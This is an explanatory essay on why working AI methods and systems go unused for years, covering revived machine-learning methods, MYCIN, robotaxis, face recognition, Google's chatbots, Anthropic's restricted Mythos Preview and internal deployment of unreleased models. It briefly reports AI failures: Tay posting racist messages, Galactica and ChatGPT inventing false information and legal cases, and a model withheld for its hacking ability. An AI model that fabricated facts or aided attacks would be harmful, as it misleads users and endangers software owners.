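An AI company can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it can afford, so manufacturing time delays the spread of AI much less than it delayed the spread of motors to factories in 1900. ChatGPT could also spread quickly because its users already had computers, phones and internet connections, which had taken decades to reach them. When a company adds an ability to a product that people already use, the diffusion lag can be close to zero, and a historical average of 40 years doesn't help predict it.

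Other complements are as slow as ever. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that every successful drug must still show a benefit in patients, which can take years to observe in chronic diseases. If designing a drug takes one year and testing it takes five, an AI system that designs it in a day shortens the total from six years to about five. Businesses that have to redesign their work around AI may adopt it slowly, as factories did with electricity, rather than as quickly as people took up ChatGPT.

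The missing complement is therefore a better guide to how long a technology will go unused than any average wait. In the 1970s, people could have followed the negotiations over standards for fax and the price of sending data for videophones. They still couldn't have predicted the exact year of adoption, and predicting when a particular AI capability will come into use is hard for similar reasons. Several machine-learning methods were also neglected until a complement became available.

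Restraint may be harder to maintain with AI. AI Impacts notes that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Keeping nuclear plants off the market also slowed their improvement, because builders had fewer chances to learn from experience. AI Impacts is very uncertain whether the same would happen with AI, since developers may be able to make dangerous systems with little deployment. AI companies already use unreleased models in their own research, so keeping a model off the market may not stop them from building better ones.

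## Which machine-learning methods were neglected for decades and then revived?

Backpropagation, convolutional networks, long short-term memory and mixture of experts have all been central to AI products, but each remained marginal for at least fifteen years after researchers first demonstrated it. For diffusion models, which many image generators use, the delay was about seven years. The neglect is often exaggerated, though. Convolutional networks were reading millions of bank cheques a day in the late 1990s, while most computer vision researchers ignored them.

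### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how to change a neural network's weights. The network makes a prediction, the program measures the error, and it then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed. Suppose that a tiny network has an input x, a first unit that computes h = w₁x and a second that computes y = w₂h. If x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the output is 3. If the right answer t was 2 and the error is E = ½(y − t)², the chain rule from calculus gives

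∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t) × h = 1 × 6 = 6

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − t) × w₂ × x = 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1

Both numbers are positive, so the program should lower both weights a little, and a small change to w₂ has six times the effect of the same change to w₁. The calculation for w₁ reuses (y − t), and in a large network this kind of reuse saves a lot of computation. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Testing the weights one at a time would take 60 million runs for a network with 60 million weights.

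Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, described the efficient version of backpropagation in 1970. He was trying to estimate rounding errors in computer calculations, according to *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019), and didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos suggested using the method for them in 1974 but published nothing on it until 1981, probably because of the AI winter (*Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning*, 2018). Several others reinvented it (*Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, 2015) before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

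Hinton has said that many people invented backpropagation before he did. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), he said the 1986 paper's contribution was to show that networks trained this way learn useful internal representations, which interested psychologists first and AI researchers later. The networks in that paper were tiny, so slow computers probably don't explain the sixteen-year delay. For most of that time, hardly anyone had connected Linnainmaa's method to a problem that AI researchers cared about.

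The enthusiasm of 1986 faded too. One early success, NETtalk, learned to pronounce written English and appeared on American breakfast television. But the support vector machine, which separates categories by the widest possible margin, later beat backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, a task that Hinton called a classic example of what backpropagation did well. Networks with many layers also trained badly, and research stagnated in the 2000s, according to *Predictive accuracy of recommender algorithms* (2024). Hinton kept going, and from 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, funded a small programme he led. Interest began to return in 2006, when he and two colleagues found a way to train deep networks one layer at a time.

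### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network searches an image for small patterns, such as edges, by sliding the same few weights across all of it. Later layers combine the edges into shapes and the shapes into objects. Using the same weights everywhere means the network has far fewer to learn and can recognise a digit that has moved slightly to the left.

Kunihiko Fukushima published the basic design, which he called the neocognitron, in Japan in 1979 and in English in 1980. His network learned its patterns without labelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network with backpropagation instead. Training took three days on a workstation and used 7,291 images of handwritten digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. When the network could refuse the hardest 9% of digits, it got about 1% wrong.

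Banks used this to read cheques. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) explains that an automatic cheque reader paid for itself once it could read half of the cheques with an error rate below 1% and leave the rest to people. On 646 printed business cheques, the paper's system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. NCR built the system into its cheque-reading machines, which American banks began using in June 1996. By 2001 these machines were reading an estimated 10% of all cheques in the United States.

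The dormancy period therefore lasted 16 years counting from Fukushima's English paper, or seven counting from LeCun's network. The next 16 years, up to 2012, were diffusion lag. "Neglected" here means that the method had a profitable niche but little influence outside it. An imperfect cheque reader was worth buying because a bank could send difficult cheques to a clerk. Photographs were much harder because objects vary more than digits do, and a useful network needed many more weights, more labelled images and faster chips.

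### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers labelled. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest on part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses for each test image, and the "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winners in 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed features, such as summaries of the edges in each patch of an image, to support vector machines.

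In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. It had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many weights as the 1998 cheque reader. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, a model sold mainly for video games. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers put half of the network on each and let the halves communicate only in certain layers.

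The network also depended on a few training tricks. Each unit output its input if that was positive and zero otherwise, instead of compressing it with a smooth curve. With this change, a smaller test network reached a given accuracy in a sixth of the training steps, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without it. To stop the network from memorising its training images, they trained it on random crops and mirror images of them. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at every training step so that no unit can rely too much on particular others.

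The usual figures for the result are 15.3% against the runner-up's 26.2%. The 15.3% entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. Five networks without that extra data got 16.4%, and a single one got 18.2%. The fairest comparison is therefore 16.4% with 26.2%, which is 37% fewer errors. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, did slightly worse than the winner of the previous year's contest, so the older approach may have been running out of improvements. (The two years' tests weren't identical.)

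Other teams switched almost at once. The contest's organisers describe the entries in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, count those that used deep learning in the early years:

| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Entries using deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | None |
| 2011 | 25.8% | None |
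| 2012 | 16.4% | One |
| 2013 | 11.7% | The vast majority |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Almost all |

Some of the change came from newcomers. Twenty-four teams took part in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, so the table doesn't show that every specialist in the older methods switched within a year. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.57%, lower than a trained person's rate of roughly 5%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

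Google bought the three researchers' start-up in March 2013 and had added a similar network to its photo search by May, about seven months after the contest.

### Long short-term memory

Speech and text arrive as sequences, which a recurrent network reads one item at a time while carrying a summary forward. Backpropagation has to send the error signal back through every step, and the signal usually shrinks on the way. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 of it remains after 100 steps, so the network can hardly learn that the beginning of a passage affects the end. Long short-term memory (LSTM) adds a memory cell that can hold its contents over many steps. In the form that became standard, the cell's contents at step t are

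cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ

where zₜ is new information and the "gates" fₜ and iₜ, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. When fₜ is 1, the signal passes back through the cell without shrinking.

*Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, introduced LSTM, a neural network that could learn across gaps of more than 1,000 steps. The tests used artificial data, so they gave companies little reason to think LSTM would work for speech recognition. The original version also lacked the forget gate, which lets a cell discard stored information. Other researchers added it in 2000, according to *xLSTM* (2024).

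Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland kept working on LSTMs, producing speech results from 2003 and later winning pattern-recognition contests. In 2006 members of the group published a training technique called connectionist temporal classification, which removed the need to mark where each sound in a recording begins and ends. In July 2015 Google said that an LSTM had cut errors in its voicemail transcriptions by 49% (Danko (2015), in *Neon prescription... or rather, New transcription for Google Voice*). Two months later Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, announced that Google had trained LSTMs with connectionist temporal classification.

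The first product to use LSTMs may have launched before 2015. In *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, Beaufays (2015) dates their launch in Android's speech recogniser to May 2012. But Sak and colleagues, including Beaufays, describe the 2012 system as an ordinary deep network, so 2015 is the safer date.

Some of the remaining problems appeared only when Google's engineers built the products. The voice search model had learned to delay identifying each sound by about 300 milliseconds, because using more of the recording made its predictions more accurate, but users would have noticed the delay. The voicemail model sometimes classified speech as noise and left long stretches of a message out of the transcript. Beaufays explains that retraining the model on its own transcripts made this worse because they had the same gaps.

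LSTM's success was fairly brief before the transformer overtook it in language processing. Researchers have since revised LSTM, as *xLSTMTime* (2024) describes. Recurrence has also returned in some models that reason without writing words.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts divides a network, or each of some of its layers, into smaller networks called experts. A gate decides how much each one contributes to the output:

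y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

E₁(x) is the first expert's answer to the input x, and g₁(x) is the weight the gate gives that answer. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton introduced the method in 1991 and tested it on telling vowels apart. Every expert ran on every input, so the method didn't save computing power.

Modern versions set most of the gate's weights to zero and don't run the corresponding experts. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each word or piece of a word. It has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion at a time. A developer can therefore enlarge a model without adding much computation to each answer.

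Until the 2010s few people had models large enough for this to matter. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google revived the method in 2017 with networks of up to 137 billion weights. The gate tends to choose a few experts early in training, and those experts then learn more and get chosen even more often, so the team added a penalty for uneven use. By 2019 Google was using a different kind of mixture, closer to the 1991 one, to rank videos on YouTube. Language models built this way became common only in 2023 and 2024, so this method too had a niche use before most people heard of it.

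### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

As t increases, aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image gradually turns into static. A neural network takes the mixture xₜ as input and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure static and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

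Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed the idea for diffusion models from physics in 2015. At the time, most image-generation researchers preferred another method, which trains one network to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. That method produced sharper images and needed only one pass through the network, while diffusion needed hundreds or thousands. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon developed a closely related approach to diffusion in 2019. The following year, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel showed that simplified training, in which the network only predicts the noise, could produce images as good as those from the competing method.

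To sell the result, developers also needed a way to tell the model what to draw, which they got from hundreds of millions of captioned images, mostly collected from the web. OpenAI began charging for DALL·E 2 in July 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion a month later. This seven-year delay is well short of the "decades" in the usual story. Delays this short may be more typical now that the field has many more researchers than it had in 1980, though one case can't establish that.

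### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), a computer scientist, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. She calls this the "hardware lottery". Her main example is deep neural networks, which she thinks were held back for decades because ordinary processors ran them poorly. Graphics cards do many simple calculations at once, which is what both video games and neural networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker notes, other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics cards.

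The argument fits convolutional networks best. AlexNet was trained on about 165 times as many images as LeCun's 1989 network and had 6,100 times as many weights. If training computation grows with the product of the two, AlexNet needed about a million times as much, and the 1989 workstation would have taken over 8,000 years to train it. Graphics cards closed only part of that gap, because ordinary processors had also become much faster by 2012.

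Even in this case, faster chips weren't enough. Krizhevsky and colleagues had trouble with their network memorising images even when it had 1.2 million of them, and most earlier collections had only tens of thousands. Rivals could use graphics cards too, and one of the winning teams in the 2011 contest trained its support vector machine on one. By early 2012 a Swiss group had used convolutional networks on graphics cards to get close to human performance on handwritten digits. That result set off nothing like the rush of 2013, which came only after a large public contest on photographs had persuaded most of the field.

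Hardware explains less about why the other four methods revived. Backpropagation revived in 1986 because of a convincing demonstration. LSTM needed recordings and a better way to train on them, although faster chips also helped. Diffusion and its rival could run on the same graphics cards in 2015, so the main changes behind diffusion's revival were a simpler training method and the captioned images. Mixture of experts suits the chips badly because it sends different inputs to different experts, and chips work best when every part does the same calculation. It came back because it saved so much computing that engineers found ways around this problem.

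All five methods would have failed on the computers of 1970, but a revival can need fast chips and still have to wait for something else. Hooker also includes software in the lottery, and programs that carry out backpropagation automatically have made it much easier to try new kinds of neural network. Her stronger claim, that the losing ideas may be just as good, is very hard to test because nobody has built the hardware that would have suited them.

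Dotan and Milli argue that the success of deep learning also changed how researchers compare methods, giving more weight to tests with plenty of data and computing power. Which method is best can depend on the test, since one may do better with a thousand examples and another with a million. On this view, people who chose support vector machines in 2000 may have been right for the problems they had, and the neglect of neural networks was partly a sensible response to small datasets.

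Hardware did matter in LSTM's decline. An LSTM has to finish one step before it starts the next, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which makes much better use of a modern chip. Chips have since become more specialized for this kind of parallel work. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, they are exceptionally good at multiplying large tables of numbers, the main calculation in current networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this specialization could shut out alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. But the start-up Inception began selling a text diffusion model that same year, so the method has not been shut out entirely.

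### Methods that have not come back

All five of these methods eventually succeeded, which makes persistence look wiser than it was. Other methods had distinguished supporters and good early results but are still unused or used only in small niches. Most leading models are transformers, and none of the following methods is a standard part of one. Companies keep the details of their newest models secret, however, so outsiders can't rule out that some of them use these methods.

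Deep belief networks started the revival of 2006. Each layer learned to reconstruct the output of the layer below, without labels, before backpropagation adjusted the whole network. Krizhevsky and colleagues left out this unsupervised pretraining in 2012 for simplicity, although they expected it to help. Better training techniques and more labelled data soon made it unnecessary. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics partly for the Boltzmann machine, on which these networks are based, but it has no important role in current products. The term "pretraining" and the general strategy later returned, but the procedure is now quite different.

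Capsule networks date from 2017, and Hinton was again one of the inventors. A capsule is a group of units that represents both whether an object is present and how it is positioned. Capsules for parts, such as a nose, predict the position of the whole face, and the network strengthens the connections where the predictions agree. Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits. However, finding the agreement takes many small, repeated calculations that run poorly on current chips, and Hooker suggests the hardware lottery may have held capsules back. Researchers still publish papers on them, but transformers took over much of computer vision in the early 2020s, and no leading developer has announced a major product based on capsules.

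Fukushima's learning rule has not been revived either. Modern convolutional networks keep the structure of his neocognitron but are trained by backpropagation.

Logic programming isn't a form of machine learning, but it is a useful test of the hardware argument because it had hardware made specially for it. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers designed for programs that reason by logical rules. The machines worked, but few people bought them, and ordinary computers soon caught up. Suitable hardware isn't enough to make a method succeed if people can't write down the rules it needs. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, still has specialist uses.

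Any of these methods could still come into use. In 2005, a sensible observer could have put deep convolutional networks for photographs on the same list.

### How sudden the revivals were

The dates depend on judgement, especially the year in which a method became a main line of research:

| Method | First shown | Main line of research | First known product | Dormancy period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
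| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 1996 or earlier | 26 years at most |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 2012 | 1996 | 16 years |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2019 or earlier | 28 years at most |
| Long short-term memory | 1997 | About 2014 | 2015, perhaps 2012 | 15–18 years |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 7 years |

Other histories use different starting points. Hooker, for instance, dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, which would add seven years. An average of the last column would also mean little, because the table contains only famous successes.

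Most of these methods took a long time to reach a product, but the time between the research revival and the product was often short. For mixture of experts, LSTM and diffusion, a product appeared within about two years of the revival, though the LSTM product came before it if the 2012 date is right. Convolutional networks already had a product, and the next important one took seven months. Someone who waited to start safety work until a method became popular among researchers would usually have had less than the three years a slow project might need.

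Popularity among researchers is a poor sign that a method will succeed, however, because methods that failed, such as deep belief networks and capsules, also attracted bursts of papers. The successful revivals surprised people outside the small communities working on them mainly because those people hadn't been paying attention. Speech researchers had worked on LSTM for more than a decade before Google's announcement, and the cheque readers had been running for 16 years when AlexNet won.

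Future revivals could be faster. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT and says that developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that the data centres exist, a company could give a promising method enormous computing power straight away. The essay predicts that if current models stop improving, there will be a few months of confusion while the leading companies try out proposals they already have. The transformer reached commercial use even sooner than the five-year figure suggests, since Google was using one in its search engine by 2019, two years after the design appeared. A neglected method that relies on multiplying large tables of numbers could use the existing data centres at once, but one like capsules would first need new software or chips, which would give outsiders more time to notice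 it.

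## Why do working AI systems stay unused, and for how long?

An AI system can work well and still go unsold because nobody wants to take responsibility for its mistakes, because a rare failure could kill someone, or because its owner fears misuse or embarrassment. Of five well-documented systems, four took between nine weeks and 23 years to reach commercial use, and the fifth never reached patients. Delays that depended on a company's own decision mostly ended within a few years, often because a competitor went ahead, while those that depended on proof of safety or on legal responsibility lasted much longer.

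### Medical advice and liability

In the 1970s, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules from specialists. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as working in a research setting and said it would need more evaluation before routine use.

That evaluation came three years later, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). The researchers took ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records and collected ten prescriptions for each: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford faculty specialists, two from less senior doctors, one from a student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They found MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time,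 compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, while two of the five faculty specialists each missed one.

The test had only ten cases, and the best specialist was only two ratings behind MYCIN, out of 80, so the result shows that MYCIN matched the specialists but not that it was better. Few AI systems of that period had passed such a careful test, yet hospitals never adopted MYCIN.

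Yu and colleagues wrote that they still didn't know whether doctors would accept MYCIN, how it would affect patients, what it would cost or how the law would treat it. If a patient died after a doctor followed the program's advice, it was unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or Stanford would be liable. MYCIN was also a nuisance to use, because a doctor had to type answers about the patient at a terminal, which could take half an hour.

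A sister program called PUFF, built with the same software, suggests that both problems mattered. A San Francisco hospital routinely used it to interpret lung tests. PUFF took most of its data from the laboratory's equipment, so nobody had to type much, and it drafted a report for a doctor to check and sign, so a doctor was clearly responsible.

MYCIN never went into clinical use. Only researchers used it, and it did no known harm, since the patients in the blind test had already been treated. In April 2018, American regulators authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. It was the first system they allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result, and its maker accepted liability for its errors.

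### Driverless cars and rare failures

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile drive across the United States, while two researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. The same year, a Mercedes converted by Ernst Dickmanns' team in Munich drove to Denmark, controlling both its steering and its speed for about 95% of the way. Neither car could replace a driver, because someone still had to watch the road for the whole trip, ready to take over.

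Failures that would be tolerable in most software are fatal on a road, and the worst ones are so rare that it takes an enormous amount of driving to measure them. Americans suffer a little more than one road death per 100 million miles. If a fleet of driverless cars had a rate of exactly one, its chance of getting through n miles without a death would be

e^(−n/100,000,000)

This falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive that far without a death to be reasonably confident that its cars were safer than people. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need nearly 14 years. (Companies can learn something sooner from minor crashes and simulations.)

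Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, started charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, at first mostly with an employee in the driver's seat. It opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020. Counting from 1995, the wait was 23 years for paid rides and 25 for public driverless ones. But the 1995 minivan only steered itself on a highway under supervision, and Tesla was selling something close to that by 2015.

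Better laser sensors, neural networks and a patient owner helped Waymo reach commercial use. Waymo also limited its service to areas it had mapped in detail, much as the early cheque-reading machines passed difficult cheques to a clerk. It could start in Arizona because the state's rules were permissive.

Researchers and test drivers were the first to use self-driving cars, and the cars caused serious harm before they entered paid service. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee was in the driver's seat to take over if the car made a mistake, but didn't do so in time.

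Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in parts of the United States. Waymo was serving 14 cities at the start of September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and added Las Vegas two weeks later. In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's regulator counted a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, but the cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

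Getting permission still takes time in each new country. Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September 2026, with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Waymo had planned to start commercial service there that month, but *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported in mid-September that the company had no permit yet.

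### Face recognition and restraint

Google had a face search tool by 2011 and chose not to release it. Google and Facebook had famous names, regulators watching them and profitable businesses to protect. A start-up had none of these, and by the mid-2010s it could build on published neural networks and billions of photographs posted online.

A Russian company did so before Clearview, the best-known example. In February 2016 it launched FindFace, an app that identified strangers from their profiles on the social network VKontakte. Within weeks, people were using it to expose and harass women who had appeared in pornography. If the wait ended with FindFace rather than Clearview, it lasted five years instead of six.

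Clearview's early users included investors and their friends, who tried the app before most police forces had heard of it. The best-documented harms came after it went on the market. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Louisiana detectives had relied on a mistaken Clearview match, and Reid spent almost a week in jail.

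Restraint gets harder to sustain as more companies become able to build a system. Suppose each capable company has a 90% chance of holding back in any given year, and they decide independently. The chance that nobody releases the system that year is 81% (0.9²) with two such companies and about 12% (0.9²⁰) with twenty. Real companies watch each other, which probably makes restraint even harder, since the first release removes much of the reason for the others to wait.

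### Google's chatbots and reputation

In January 2020 Google researchers published a paper on Meena, a chatbot that could hold a conversation on almost any subject. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 but didn't open either to the public as a general chatbot. Two of Meena's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google that year to start Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

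Google's leaders had reason to worry about embarrassment. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after people got it to post racist messages within a day of its launch. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta launched Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took down the public version after three days because it generated false information. In December 2022 Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to be more cautious.

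Google may have held back to protect its business as well as its reputation, since answering a question with a chatbot cost more than showing search results and left less room for advertisements. When the company finally demonstrated its chatbot Bard in February 2023, a wrong answer about a telescope contributed to a one-day fall of about $100 billion in its parent company's market value. Google still opened Bard to the public the following month, because by then staying out of the market was a greater risk than releasing a chatbot that made mistakes.

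The first products comparable to Meena appeared less than three years after its paper. Google's staff were the first users, and in 2022 one engineer became convinced that LaMDA was sentient. Most of the known harm followed public release. In June 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court papers that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

### Claude Mythos Preview and misuse

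Anthropic published a description of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the model's hacking ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, rather than from training specifically for hacking. On a test of exploiting software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

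On 2 June Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A week later it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. General sale began nine weeks after the public demonstration, but there was no wait for commercial use if the selected organisations count as customers.

Anthropic ended the wait by adding safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers therefore got most of Mythos Preview's abilities in June, but perhaps not the hacking ability that had made the company hold the model back. Anthropic has kept this arrangement since, selling Fable 5.1 while restricting access to Mythos 5.1 (*Verbal tics in frontier language models*, 2026).

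Anthropic and the selected organisations were the first users, and their known uses were mostly defensive. The main threat to this kind of restraint is another developer catching up. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found two leading Chinese models performed as well on hacking tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a company that withholds a model to give defenders a head start can count on months at most.

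### Projects that never became success stories

These five cases are famous, and four of them ended with a product. Many other AI projects end without anyone outside hearing about them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, collected 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI controversies and another 17 cases from a survey of people who work on AI. (In five of the 17, the organisation had carried on, although the respondent thought it should have stopped.)

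The causes differed sharply between the two groups. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases but only 3 of the 17 survey cases. A lack of money, computing power or expertise was a factor in 4 public cases and 9 survey cases. Technical problems were the most common in the survey, affecting 14 cases. Teams couldn't get the data, couldn't measure what they wanted to predict, or found that the model didn't perform well enough. One team trying to identify high-risk labour operations struggled to find out which ones were actually offending, so it had little data to train or test the system on.

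Each sample has an obvious bias. The database of controversies mostly contains systems that upset someone, and 85% of its abandoned systems had already been deployed. The survey had only 28 usable responses, from volunteers. Still, the survey is probably closer to what usually happens before launch, and suggests that mundane obstacles stop more projects than fear of harm does. Public explanations can also mislead. Critics had complained about misinformation from Alpaca, a Stanford language model, but when the researchers took down its demonstration, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

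Many unused AI systems later return to use. Chappidi and Singh excluded some candidate systems because the owners had only paused them or moved them elsewhere. Uber stopped its test cars in Tempe after the fatal crash but later resumed testing in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its applicant-screening software and kept selling the rest. Survey respondents also expected their employers to return to abandoned projects if they had more time, more staff or a suitable partner. Anyone who tracks dormant capabilities could ask developers what would make them start again, then watch for those conditions.

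### How long whole sectors take

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) estimates that AI coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release. It also estimates that medical systems that match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research often take three to five more years to come into wide use, because regulators must approve them, hospitals must fit them into their routines, and doctors must be trained.

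The coding estimate starts when a product is released, so it measures the diffusion lag, while the medical estimate starts with success in research and so includes the dormancy period as well. The two estimates are therefore not a direct comparison between fast and slow sectors.

The evidence behind the coding estimate is thin. Bengio and colleagues cite *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2023), a January 2023 survey of 410 developers about how they used the tools and what annoyed them. Liang and colleagues invited people who had already shown an interest in GitHub Copilot or a rival, Tabnine, and about 4% replied. Such a survey can help explain why people reject a suggestion, but it can't show what share of all developers used the assistants or how that share grew from year to year.

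Later data suggest that the lower end of the range is realistic. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents, which can carry out whole programming tasks, in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It estimated adoption at 22% to 29% by 21 February 2026, although most of the best-known agents had been on the market for about a year or less. The true figure may be higher, since agents don't always leave traces.

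For the medical estimate, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 Brookings article by the economists Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis about why health care lags in adopting AI. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) suggests that adoption is still low. It found that 27% of American hospitals reported using AI in their operations, 14% employed people with AI skills and 8% had staff who published research on AI. None of these figures directly measures the use of AI in diagnosis.

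Doctors have taken up AI faster. PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet* cites a survey in which 66% of American physicians had used AI tools in 2024, up from 38% in 2023, mainly for administrative or low-risk tasks. Yet Google researchers had already reported in 2016 that a neural network could detect diabetic eye disease about as well as specialists. A delay of three to five years may be a fair estimate for a diagnostic system that succeeds, but it is too short for a typical one if many, like MYCIN, never reach hospitals.

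### Unreleased models inside AI companies

A company can use a model heavily for months before releasing it to customers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and four expected public release. One researcher predicted that a company would never sell its largest model and would instead use it to train cheaper ones for customers. The public might then see steady improvement without learning how far ahead the largest model was.

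Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap reliably, but Mythos Preview gives a rough idea. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts it at 161 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 152 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Between two earlier Claude models, the score had risen by about 16 points a year. At that rate, nine points is

9 / 16.36 ≈ 0.55 years

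or between six and seven months of progress. At the faster pace of early 2026 it was only about two months. The Mythos score is also imprecise, because the paper's figure comes from a chart. And Anthropic told the world about Mythos Preview, so the gap could be larger for a model that a company keeps secret.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that people should distinguish "unreleased" models from "internally deployed" ones. A company may use a publicly available model internally to write its training code or run its safety tests, and mistakes there could affect every later model. Unreleased models raise other problems, because outsiders can't easily assess what they can do or how much damage a thief could do with them.

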